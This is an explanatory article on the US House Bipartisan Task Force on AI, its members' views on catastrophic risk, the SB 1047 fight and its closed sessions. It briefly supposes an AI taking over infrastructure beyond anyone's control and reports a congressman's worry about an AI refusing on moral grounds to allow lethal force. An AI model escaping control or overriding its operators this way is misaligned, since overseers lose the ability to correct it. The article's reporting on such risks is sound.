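# The US House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and its treatment of catastrophic risk

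## How the Task Force was created and what it could do

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, twelve from each party. The House's Republican and Democratic leaders created it on 20 February 2024. On 17 December 2024 it published its only report, a survey of AI policy in areas ranging from farming and health care to the armed forces. Most of the report concerns ordinary questions of government. But the Task Force began its work less than a year after some of the best-known scientists in the field and the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly warned that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. How it responded to that warning depended partly on what its members believed and partly on what kind of body it was.

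### The debate at the start of 2024

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, four months later. GPT-4 was then the standard example of a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. As AI improves, models lose this status, so a frontier model of early 2024 is an ordinary one by the end of 2026.

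Warnings followed within weeks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies building advanced AI systems.

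*Catastrophic risk*, in this debate, means the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI. If terrorists used a chatbot to help engineer a virus that killed ten million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An example would be an AI system that took control of the world's infrastructure and that nobody could ever switch off. Much of the worry about extinction concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, but a single system that could replace a good lawyer, accountant and programmer would come close to meeting most of them. Nobody had built one by early 2024, and many researchers thought the alarm was misplaced.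 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed talk of extinction outright, and other critics complained that it drew attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as biased hiring software.

In October 2023, before Congress had acted, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies that trained the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order was partly a response to concern about *CBRN threats* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), such as a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. It also told the Commerce Department to study *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) anyone can download and then run or modify. Thousands of people did this with Meta's Llama 2 after its release in July 2023. The developer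 cannot withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it. Because any president can revoke an executive order, lasting duties on AI companies needed a statute.

In the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced a framework for AI legislation in June 2023 and then held closed-door forums with senators, experts and executives, according to TIME's *How a New Bipartisan Task Force Is Thinking About Artificial Intelligence*, published the week the Task Force began. One forum, in December 2023, dealt with doomsday scenarios. Schumer and three colleagues turned the series into a roadmap in May 2024. The House had done less, partly because it had voted out its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, in autumn 2023 and spent weeks in turmoil. Neither chamber had produced much AI law, and Reuters headlined its 2024 article on the Task Force *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls*. In California,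 meanwhile, state senator Scott Wiener had introduced a bill that would require developers of powerful AI systems to test them for safety, arguing that Congress had not come close to passing one.

### The charge, the members and the timetable

Mike Johnson of Louisiana, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the Democratic leader, announced the Task Force together. Its purpose, according to the announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), was to explore how Congress could keep America ahead in AI, while also considering "guardrails that may be appropriate" to protect the country from "current and emerging threats". American leadership was the main goal, and protection was secondary. "Emerging threats" is broad enough to include everything Hinton feared, and nothing in the charge prevented members from considering extinction. But neither leader mentioned catastrophe.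 The only danger either leader described with any precision was misuse by "bad actors", which does not cover the possibility of AI itself slipping out of control.

Johnson made Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, the chairman, and Jeffries chose Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI from the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded a video game company, FarSight Studios. The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025) describes him as the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in the field. Lieu studied computer science at Stanford. Among the other members, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had programmed neural networks as a young particle physicist in the 1990s, and Don Beyer, a 73-year-old Virginia Democrat, was taking a master's in machine learning while serving in Congress, according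 to TIME.

Each leader picked twelve members, so neither party could win a vote without help from the other. On nearly all House committees, the majority party has enough seats to win alone. The members came from 20 committees, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), and the leaders had intended that spread. Foster told TIME that he had once counted seven committees claiming some part of information technology, and he took this to mean that none was really in charge of it. A body with members from all of them might overcome that problem.

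Johnson and Jeffries set no public deadline. On the day of the launch, a Courthouse News reporter asked Johnson's office when the group would first meet and how long it would have, but got no immediate reply. Beyer hoped bills would reach Biden's desk that year. By November, when Obernolte spoke to the Washington radio station WTOP for its *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), the report was due at the end of the year. The Task Force delivered it two weeks early, after meeting 25 times.

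### An advisory body

A House bill normally starts in a standing committee, a permanent panel with authority over a field such as energy or the armed forces. The committee studies the bill, may amend it, and votes on whether to recommend it to the full House. Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, calls this power legislative jurisdiction. The guide lists task forces as "informal groups", along with party committees and clubs of members, and does not cover them further. The AI Task Force had no jurisdiction, so it could not send a bill to the floor. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* reported at the launch that the group would write a report but no legislation.

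Task forces have sometimes done much more than that. *The Use of Task Forces in the House* (Oleszek, 1999) traces how party leaders had used them since the late 1970s to get around committees. Committee chairmen resented the practice. In 1991 Dan Rostenkowski, the Democrat who ran the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, compared it to a contagious disease. In the 102nd Congress (1991 to 1993), House Democrats adopted a party rule that gave committees at least five legislative days to review whatever a task force produced. In 1995 Speaker Newt Gingrich had eight members of his choosing draft a major Medicare bill outside the usual channels. But most of the groups Oleszek described belonged to one party, and their power came from a Speaker who had a majority and wanted a particular bill. Johnson and Jeffries asked their Task Force to find out what the House might want, and to develop its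 proposals "in consultation with committees of jurisdiction". That requirement probably reassured the chairmen, and it gave people outside the Task Force a say in what it recommended.

The report is not binding, so no committee had to hold a hearing on it and no agency had to change a rule. Obernolte acknowledged to reporters on the day of publication that it would be effective only if future Congresses carried out some of its proposals, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. All 24 members had endorsed 14 bills, Beyer said in a webinar covered by Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). Some of the bills got through committee in 2024, but none reached a vote of the full House. Sponsors reintroduced all of them in the next Congress, and by late May 2025 no committee had taken any of them up.

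Obernolte told The Ripon Society in February 2025 that he would love to see the Task Force return as a select committee, because AI touched nearly every policy committee and something had to prompt them all to act. A select committee would have more standing, since the House usually creates one by a resolution of the whole chamber and can give it the power to consider bills. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, said that members of both parties also wanted a select committee. In April 2026, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the Task Force's former leaders, introduced an ordinary bill instead, the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals. Lieu's office said the bill was meant to implement key recommendations of the Task Force's report.

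### What both parties could sign

The Task Force had no power to compel anyone, so its only authority came from its members' agreement. NOTUS reported that they adopted the recommendations unanimously, and two months later Lieu told Axios (2025), "We all signed onto a bipartisan report." Those who signed included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist from New York, and Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican from the hard-right Freedom Caucus.

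Because the Task Force was evenly split between the parties and its text was unanimous, the range of positions it could take was fairly narrow. Proposing a mandatory licence to train frontier models, or a new federal AI regulator, would have needed the consent of Republicans who, as Axios (2024) observed, wanted a hands-off approach. Dismissing catastrophe as science fiction would have needed the consent of members in both parties who took the possibility seriously. Proposals to study or monitor a risk could still win agreement, since a member can support monitoring a danger while thinking it remote.

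*Sectoral regulation* is also acceptable to both parties. Existing agencies regulate AI, each in its own field, and there is no general AI law or AI regulator. Obernolte's favourite example is that an AI error that would be unacceptable in a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration already oversees, may be harmless in a video game. The approach appeals to Republicans because it creates no new bureaucracy, and to Democrats because somebody with legal powers is in charge of the device. It is a less obvious fit for catastrophic risk, because a frontier model is general by design. If a user sets out to make a pathogen with one, or if the model itself begins to act against its developer's wishes, it is hard to say which sector the problem belongs to.

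Axios judged that the finished report offered mostly "broad principles rather than prescriptive policy solutions". Bargaining between the parties could have produced that result, but so could consultation with so many committees or genuine uncertainty about AI. Lieu cited uncertainty in the release from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), where he wrote that with AI changing so fast "we don't know what we don't know" and called the report only a first step. In February the leaders had promised principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals", but the December release listed only principles and recommendations, a small sign that the ambition had shrunk. The wording of a press release is weak evidence, and the members did back those 14 bills. Still, Obernolte had said at the launch that the report would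 detail the regulatory standards the country needed, and it contains rather few.

### The report in outline

The report is 273 pages long. It opens with seven guiding principles, followed by 15 chapters on subjects including national security, data privacy, civil rights, open and closed systems, energy, and financial services. Most chapters end with findings, which describe the current situation, and recommendations to Congress. Obernolte told The Ripon Society that the members wrote it as a checklist for future Congresses, starting with the 119th, which convened on 3 January 2025.

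It could realistically have served only that Congress. When the report came out, the House had a few working days left in the year, and Donald Trump had won the presidential election six weeks earlier. On the afternoon of the press conference, Obernolte was due to meet David Sacks, the investor Trump had picked to run AI policy in the White House.

Published counts of the recommendations differ. The text contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations, but the letter at the front puts the number of recommendations at 85, and that figure was still being used in a September 2026 news item on the Office of Ted Lieu's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Bloomberg Government's *AI innovation, guardrails outlined in bipartisan House roadmap* (2024) gives "more than 150" findings and recommendations together, which is correct on either count.

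## What members had said about AI risk by 2024

Both leaders of the Task Force had been writing and giving interviews about the dangers of AI for about a year before Johnson and Jeffries chose them. How dangerous a member thought AI was did not determine what the member wanted Congress to do about it. Some members, for example, held roughly the view that a chatbot might one day help a terrorist build a biological weapon, but opposed licences for chatbots because controls on laboratory equipment looked more promising.

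### Jay Obernolte

Obernolte studied computer engineering at the California Institute of Technology and was working on a doctorate in AI when his video game business became successful, according to WTOP. He drew on that background to tell audiences that they were afraid of the wrong thing. Obernolte (2023) blamed films and sensational news for the picture of robots "with red laser eyes" and of sentient computers starting a nuclear war in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, a May op-ed for The Hill. He repeated the laser-eyes image a month later in an essay for The Ripon Forum, a magazine close to the Republican Party, and again when he spoke to WTOP in November 2024.

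Obernolte usually put the danger to privacy first. Companies often strip names from personal data before they sell or share it, so that nobody can trace a record to a person. He worried that AI could reassemble the scattered pieces and build a model of each person's behavior, which somebody could use to influence what that person does or thinks. Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he told guests at a dinner this was what kept him up at night. He also feared deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people), foreign disinformation and a surveillance state like China's. In a January 2024 interview with Fox News, he added monopoly, because a few companies were doing the most advanced research behind closed doors.

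In The Hill he called the real risks of AI "far more abstract, but still equally concerning". But his reason for ruling out a takeover was weak. In The Ripon Forum he wrote that AI is "fundamentally still just software" and can only do what people tell it to do. A few paragraphs earlier he had described neural networks as learning from experience in the way human brains do, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Training, not the developers, produces the rules behind a large language model's answers, and the developers often find out afterwards what the model can do.

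The film robot was also easy to dismiss. Many of the warnings of 2023 were about people using AI to do enormous damage, which requires no robot and no machine with goals of its own. Neither of Obernolte's two essays from that year mentions biological weapons. At the Ripon dinner he did say that AI would raise the productivity of people "that do not mean well". That description covers people making pathogens as well as swindlers, but he did not elaborate.

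Obernolte's objections to a licensing regime concerned who would regulate AI and how well they understood it, and did not depend on the risk being small. In March 2023, shortly before the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause, he warned against regulating "without understanding what we're doing" (ABC News, *Lawmakers research AI to help better legislate tech*, 2023). When Fox News asked him about the letter the following month, he said that Congress first had to name the bad outcomes it wanted to prevent, and that even the "deep thinkers" who signed could not say exactly what they feared. The European Parliament was then considering a law that, as Fox described it, would require developers to get a permit. Obernolte said that copying it would only hand the problem from legislators to officials who understood it no better. In The Hill, he added that voters have their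 most direct say in government through Congress and would lose that say to a bureaucracy.

He also objected on practical grounds that a pause would bind people who follow rules while China and other "unscrupulous actors" carried on, and he doubted that Congress had much power to order one. He told WTOP that Apple and Google could pay lawyers to deal with heavy regulation, but two people starting a company in a garage could not. He thought existing agencies were already coping. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, had processed more than a thousand applications involving AI in medical devices. He still wanted Congress to act. In 2023 he was pressing for a federal privacy law, and at the dinner he proposed passing ten AI bills every year because he thought the technology moved too fast for one big act to settle anything.

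### Ted Lieu and the national AI commission

Lieu also thought that Congress understood AI poorly, but he drew a different conclusion. On 23 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, the New York Times published his article *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023). Its opening paragraph describes autonomous weapons roaming the streets and hackers launching devastating cyberattacks. ChatGPT wrote that paragraph, and in the next one Lieu told readers that he had asked it for something attention-grabbing.

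Lieu's own examples included a Tesla, apparently running on its self-driving software, that stopped suddenly in a San Francisco tunnel and caused a pile-up that injured nine people. He also wrote that recommendation algorithms had helped to radicalise terrorists and that police facial recognition made more mistakes with darker skin. The article does not discuss extinction or an AI system escaping control. At this stage Lieu and Obernolte both worried mainly about harms that had already happened or were clearly coming, though Lieu gave more attention to discrimination and physical injury.

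Lieu argued that Congress could never write a separate law for each use of AI, since his own bill on facial recognition had taken more than two years to draft. He called for a dedicated federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs even though nobody fully understands how they act on millions of different bodies. An agency could hire experts, move faster than Congress and reverse its own mistakes. It might regulate self-driving cars but not smart toasters. He conceded that Congress would not create such an agency without preparation, and proposed a commission to design it.

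On 20 June 2023 he introduced that proposal with Eshoo and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican who never served on the Task Force. The *National AI Commission Act* (2023) would let each party appoint ten of the 20 commissioners. They would deliver an interim report within six months, a final report six months after that, and a follow-up a year later. They would also study whether the government could create a structure to oversee "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose", a category close to what people now call frontier models. The final report would have to set out a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework".

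Like Lieu's commission, the Task Force was split equally between the parties, and it had roughly a year to work. But if Lieu saw it as a substitute for his commission, it was a weaker one, because its members were politicians rather than outside experts and nobody instructed them to design binding rules.

Because the bill only set up an inquiry, organisations with very different views of the danger could support it. *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), a release from the Office of Ted Lieu, carries endorsements from the Future of Life Institute and the Information Technology Industry Council. The institute compared the risks of advanced AI with those of nuclear weapons, while the council, a trade association, favoured understanding AI before regulating it. Sarah T. Roberts, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Selvin,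 in the university magazine profile *Congressman Ted Lieu* (2023), that she also supported the commission but feared industry would have too much influence over it. The bill eventually had eleven sponsors, six Democrats and five Republicans (LegiScan, *National AI Commission Act*, 2023). The House sent it to the Science Committee on the day Lieu introduced it, and it went no further.

Lieu signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on extinction released three weeks before he introduced the commission bill. His signature is the clearest evidence that one of the Task Force's two leaders took the possibility of extinction seriously. It is poor evidence of what he wanted to do about it, because the statement asks for no particular policy. In his quotation for the bill's launch, he mentioned only "significant harm".

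By that summer Lieu also sounded more cautious about regulation. He told TIME that if a rule would harm innovation and other countries were not adopting it, the United States should hold back "unless we actually have to". In the meantime he favoured laws on "discrete problems", such as a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. Although he had signed a warning about human extinction, his position was by then fairly close to Obernolte's approach of ten bills a year.

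### The letter against California's SB 1047

In August 2024, halfway through the Task Force's work, eight House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, the most ambitious frontier AI bill in the country. The bill, written by Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to address any danger they found, and be able to shut down any model still under their control. The state's attorney general could sue developers who failed to comply.

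Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, led the opposition. On 7 August she sent Wiener a letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She complained that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable" ones, by which she meant misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. On 15 August, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa sent the joint letter to Newsom. Of these, only Eshoo and Bera sat on the Task Force, according to the membership list from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries. Lieu and Sara Jacobs, the Task Force's two other California Democrats, did not sign, but that does not mean they supported the bill.

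Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes the eight members' arguments. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", so the law would rest on standards still in development. They repeated Lofgren's contrast, calling the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" while it largely ignored misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. They argued that no developer could fully control what other people did with an open-weight model, and that trying to do so would undermine users' privacy. They also expected the bill to put California's economy at risk for "very little public safety benefit".

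An Assembly committee passed the bill the same day, with amendments that Anthropic had suggested. As Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported, the amendments dropped a planned state agency, removed the threat of perjury charges, and let the attorney general sue only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. Four days later, in a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that the bill was better but they still opposed it. They liked its whistleblower protections, its planned public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the new requirement that developers report publicly on their models.

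The second letter better shows what a member of the Task Force believed about catastrophe, because Eshoo signed it by name and it deals directly with weapons. She and Lofgren did not deny that AI might help someone build a CBRN weapon, but they argued that SB 1047 was the wrong way to prevent it. They said that anyone making a weapon needs physical tools, which the federal government can control, while California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a modified model that Californians would then download. They also called AI safety "an unsolved technical challenge" and gave this as a reason not to legislate yet.

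This is a serious argument, but it has gaps. Controlling laboratory equipment would not help prevent a cyberattack on the power grid, another danger Wiener listed. Testing models and controlling equipment are also compatible, so arguing for one does not rule out the other. In a footnote, the two members overstated their case by saying that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of sparks of artificial general intelligence in language models. The paper they cited, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues more narrowly that apparently sudden jumps in a model's ability can result from how researchers score the tests. The abilities may still be real and growing.

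Wiener had already answered Lofgren's first letter by the time the eight wrote to Newsom. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he said his bill concerned new pathogens and attacks that could shut down the grid or the banks, not extinction. He called these harms catastrophic "though not necessarily existential". He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified weapons of mass destruction as a possible threat from their models, and that the largest developers had already promised governments to do the kind of testing the bill required. The California legislature was dealing with deepfakes and discrimination in separate bills, he wrote, and about 30 AI bills were still under consideration. He answered the concern about missing standards by citing draft guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just issued, and he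 warned that legislators who waited for perfect standards would never pass anything.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the joint letter's signers in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi accused them of forcing a false choice between present and future harms, and said that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". As evidence, Gandhi cited AI systems that had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and a study in which researchers turned GPT-4 into a crude website hacker. Gandhi added that members of Congress who thought this was a federal matter were free to pass a law overriding California's.

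Much of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence. Lofgren had looked for actual harm from advanced models on the scale of mass casualties and found little sign of it. Wiener and Gandhi pointed to tests of what models could do and to the trend in the results. Both sides could be right about the facts, but a legislature that accepts only harm that has already happened will act early on deepfakes and too late on an engineered pandemic. The phrase "hypothetical existential risks" obscured this problem by grouping extinction, which the bill did not need as a justification, with a pathogen or a blackout. In their second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo changed their terms to "speculative" and "demonstratable" misuse, and the Task Force's report repeated that contrast four months later.

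Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, for reasons that only partly matched those of the bill's opponents. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether the law should single out models by training cost or look at the actual risks of each system, whatever its size. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that the matter belonged to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then asked the bill's opponents in Congress to pass the parts they had said they liked, starting with whistleblower protection (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

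### How far the division followed party

Opinion about catastrophic risk did not follow party lines. Two Democrats on the Task Force signed the California letter, whose phrase "hypothetical existential risks" was closer to Obernolte's remark about laser-eyed robots than to the statement that Lieu, their co-chair, had signed. Buck, a Republican, said when he joined Lieu's bill that AI might pose "a great risk for our national security".

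Party mattered more on the question of what to do. Lieu had asked for a new regulator and Obernolte had argued against one from the start, in line with their parties' general attitudes to regulation. Even so, Beyer agreed with Obernolte that the United States should avoid what both saw as the European Union's onerous bureaucracy, according to WTOP. Five Republicans had also sponsored a bill whose stated purpose was to prepare binding rules. Eshoo helped to introduce that bill in 2023, then opposed binding rules for frontier models in California a year later. Her positions were compatible, because she thought the subject belonged to Congress and the science was not ready, but they show that support for an inquiry is a poor guide to support for a law.

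Obernolte's account of the Task Force's first meeting, held in Johnson's office, gives some idea of what the less outspoken members cared about. He told Fox News afterwards that people had raised deepfakes in elections, unfair bias and intellectual property, and had discussed whether to create a broad licensing scheme or give existing regulators more power. He did not mention catastrophic risk, but somebody may well have brought it up, since he was summarising a private conversation for a reporter and had his own views about which dangers were real. Most of the evidence about the twelve Republican members also comes from Obernolte.

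Obernolte, Lieu and Eshoo all believed that Congress did not yet understand advanced AI well enough to write comprehensive rules for it. Obernolte wanted clearer goals before any licensing, Lieu wanted a commission to report first, and Eshoo wanted better science. None of them had said publicly how much evidence Congress would need before writing such rules.

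## Whom the Task Force heard, and what is known of what they said

The Task Force spent about ten months collecting evidence, largely by inviting people to speak to its members. Appendix II of its report lists 16 kinds of session and names a little under 60 speakers. The report gives the number of experts as over one hundred, so the appendix leaves out more than 40.

No session on the list was devoted to catastrophic risk or AGI, probably in part because of how Obernolte picked the subjects. In March 2024 he told Fox News that the report would rest on several "pillars" drawn from the members' concerns, and that he might hold "a hearing or two" on each. A subject needed members who cared about it, and he did not mention catastrophe in his account of the first meeting. The dangers of frontier models could still come up in sessions on other subjects, most likely in three kinds of session.

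| Session | Speakers | How frontier risk could come up |
|---|---|---|
| Roundtables with executives and experts | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Alexandr Wang (Scale AI), Tom Siebel (C3 AI), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) | Several had publicly warned of a catastrophe or ridiculed the idea |
| Open and closed models | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Tim Fist (Institute for Progress), Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face), Nik Marda (Mozilla) | A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous |
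| Standards | Included the AI Safety Institute | The institute's job was to test advanced models |

The Senate had held a forum on long-term risk and doomsday scenarios on the morning of 6 December 2023, with an hour on the risks and an hour on possible solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked the participants whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, how many more breakthroughs superintelligence would require, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down. The guests included Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for dangerous models. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, some participants saw AGI as a threat to human existence, while others doubted that it would arrive soon.

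So the senators did not get a consensus either. But each guest had to address the question, whereas a House roundtable with Altman could have been entirely about electricity or competition with China.

### Closed meetings

Obernolte and Lieu originally planned to hold some sessions in public. In an interview for The Washington Post's *House AI task force leaders take long view on regulating the tools* (2024), Obernolte promised "open meetings in a traditional hearing format" for transparency. He also wanted closed meetings, so that members could ask questions that might make them look ignorant. Other senators were then criticizing Schumer for closing his forums to the public. Obernolte told Fox News that he was inclined to start with closed meetings, where witnesses too could speak more freely, and hold open ones later.

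It is not clear that he ever did. In November he told WTOP that the Task Force had held more than 15 hearings, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025) counted 25 "hearings and roundtables" in all. A congressional hearing is usually a formal public session that produces a transcript and written testimony. No transcript of a Task Force hearing has been found, so Obernolte may have been using the word for private meetings with invited speakers. The lack of transcripts is weak evidence that every session was closed, since a temporary group without a committee's staff or website could have held an open meeting that left little trace. Because the Task Force was not a committee, it was not bound by the House rules that require committees to meet in public unless they vote to close a hearing, and to ask witnesses for written testimony in advance.

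Obernolte's argument for privacy was sound as it applied to the members. In an ordinary hearing, members speak for five minutes each, alternating between the parties, and often for the cameras. If a member asks on television what a neural network is, an opponent may use the clip in an advertisement. Obernolte dropped the usual order of seniority and party, and Ocasio-Cortez told Bloomberg Government that the result was "a pretty collaborative environment". Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said that Obernolte encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves and did not push his own conclusions. In the spring Obernolte also had the members to dinner at his home on Capitol Hill. Colleagues gave this praise to a reporter writing a profile of him, but it came from members as politically far apart as Ocasio-Cortez and Issa.

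People who were not in the room have difficulty checking how the Task Force used its evidence. Suppose an executive told members in mid-2024 that his company's next model could not possibly help anyone make a pathogen. Nobody outside the room could compare that forecast with what the model later did, and no biologist would have had the chance to dispute it at the time. Readers also cannot tell whether the report covers a subject only briefly because the speakers thought it unimportant, because they disagreed, or because nobody asked about it.

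This matters more when the speakers have money at stake. In an October 2024 letter to congressional leaders, Scale AI (2024) listed its "roundtables with the House AI Task Force" among the times it had shared its expertise. The company wrote the letter to get its own priorities into Congress's end-of-year legislation. According to FedScoop's *Scale AI pushes Congress to take action on AI data, safety issues*, those priorities concerned safety, data and definitions. A company can properly both advise and lobby Congress, but public testimony would have let its competitors and critics see whether it gave the Task Force the same advice it gave congressional leaders.

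The Senate forums were closed too, but the organisers asked each participant for a written statement of up to five pages. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argues that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has worked on this danger for longer than almost anyone. Because the statement is public, critics can read Bourgon's argument and answer it. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Chuck Schumer, provides a similar public record of an earlier session, at which both Andreessen and Tegmark were guests. The House Task Force also heard both men but published no statement from either.

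For a few speakers, testimony given elsewhere is a partial substitute for a record of what they told the Task Force. On 21 March 2024 a House Oversight subcommittee held a public hearing on President Biden's AI policy. *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024) includes written testimony from Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who are all on the Task Force's list. All three think tanks favour light regulation. Thierer (2024) warned the subcommittee against trapping innovators in a "regulatory cage" and attached ten principles for AI policy that he had addressed to the Task Force the day after its creation.

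Thierer's advice is public, so it can be compared with the outcome. The Task Force did not create a regulatory cage, but he was still not satisfied. *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), a podcast from three days after the report came out, discusses his main complaint, that the report had not done enough about the growing number of state AI laws. Most of the others on the list left nothing comparable written for the Task Force.

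The House has continued to hold private meetings on AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies briefed the Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors in April 2026. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, was also holding private roundtables with AI executives and discussing that work with Obernolte. But when a House Oversight subcommittee held its own AI roundtable that month, a reporter recorded what individual members asked. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reproduces the article, in which John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worries that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. The article gives the public a record of a member asking about control of a powerful system, and no similar record survives from the Task Force's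 2024 sessions.

### The executives, the investor and the physicist

No known press account describes what the seven speakers said at the roundtables. Scale AI's letter confirms that the company took part but does not describe the conversation. There is plenty of evidence of what most of the seven said elsewhere in 2023 and 2024, but it shows what they believed, or at least wanted the public to think they believed, rather than what members heard.

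Sam Altman had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry and proposed licences for the most capable models. Several senators liked the idea of an independent agency. AI Now Institute's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges AI Regulation in Senate Hearing* quotes its managing director, Sarah Myers West, who found it ironic that the people voicing concern were rapidly commercialising the same technology, and noted that Altman showed no sign of slowing down. In September 2024, while the Task Force was still at work, he wrote in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days would be the end of 2032).

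Altman may not have repeated all this to the House. He had met Speaker Johnson in January 2024, before the Task Force existed. Observer-Reporter's *Speaker Johnson meets with OpenAI CEO* quotes Johnson as saying afterwards that "Sam agrees, that there are some dangers", and reports that Altman declined to give specifics. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, where he and three other executives urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, called this "a notable shift in posture". The Task Force's roundtable took place at some point between the two Senate hearings, so he may have argued there for licences, for a hands-off approach, or for neither.

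Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave the development of powerful AI to companies alone. He was particularly concerned that there was no agreed way to test what the models could do. The best guide on timing is his colleague Kaplan (2023), who told senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that an impact of this size might start to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade". Anthropic became more urgent as the Task Force was finishing its report, calling on governments at the end of October 2024 to act within 18 months.

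Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does not run an AI company. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. That October he took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum as an invited expert. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* reports his view that lawmakers were too slow on existential risk. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) sets out his five policy recommendations. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (Tegmark, 2024), he praised the senators for recognising the risks from AGI and blamed corporate profit for an "AI arms race". Altman and Clark were among those competing in that race, so the three who took catastrophe most seriously disagreed on whether the companies could be part of the solution.

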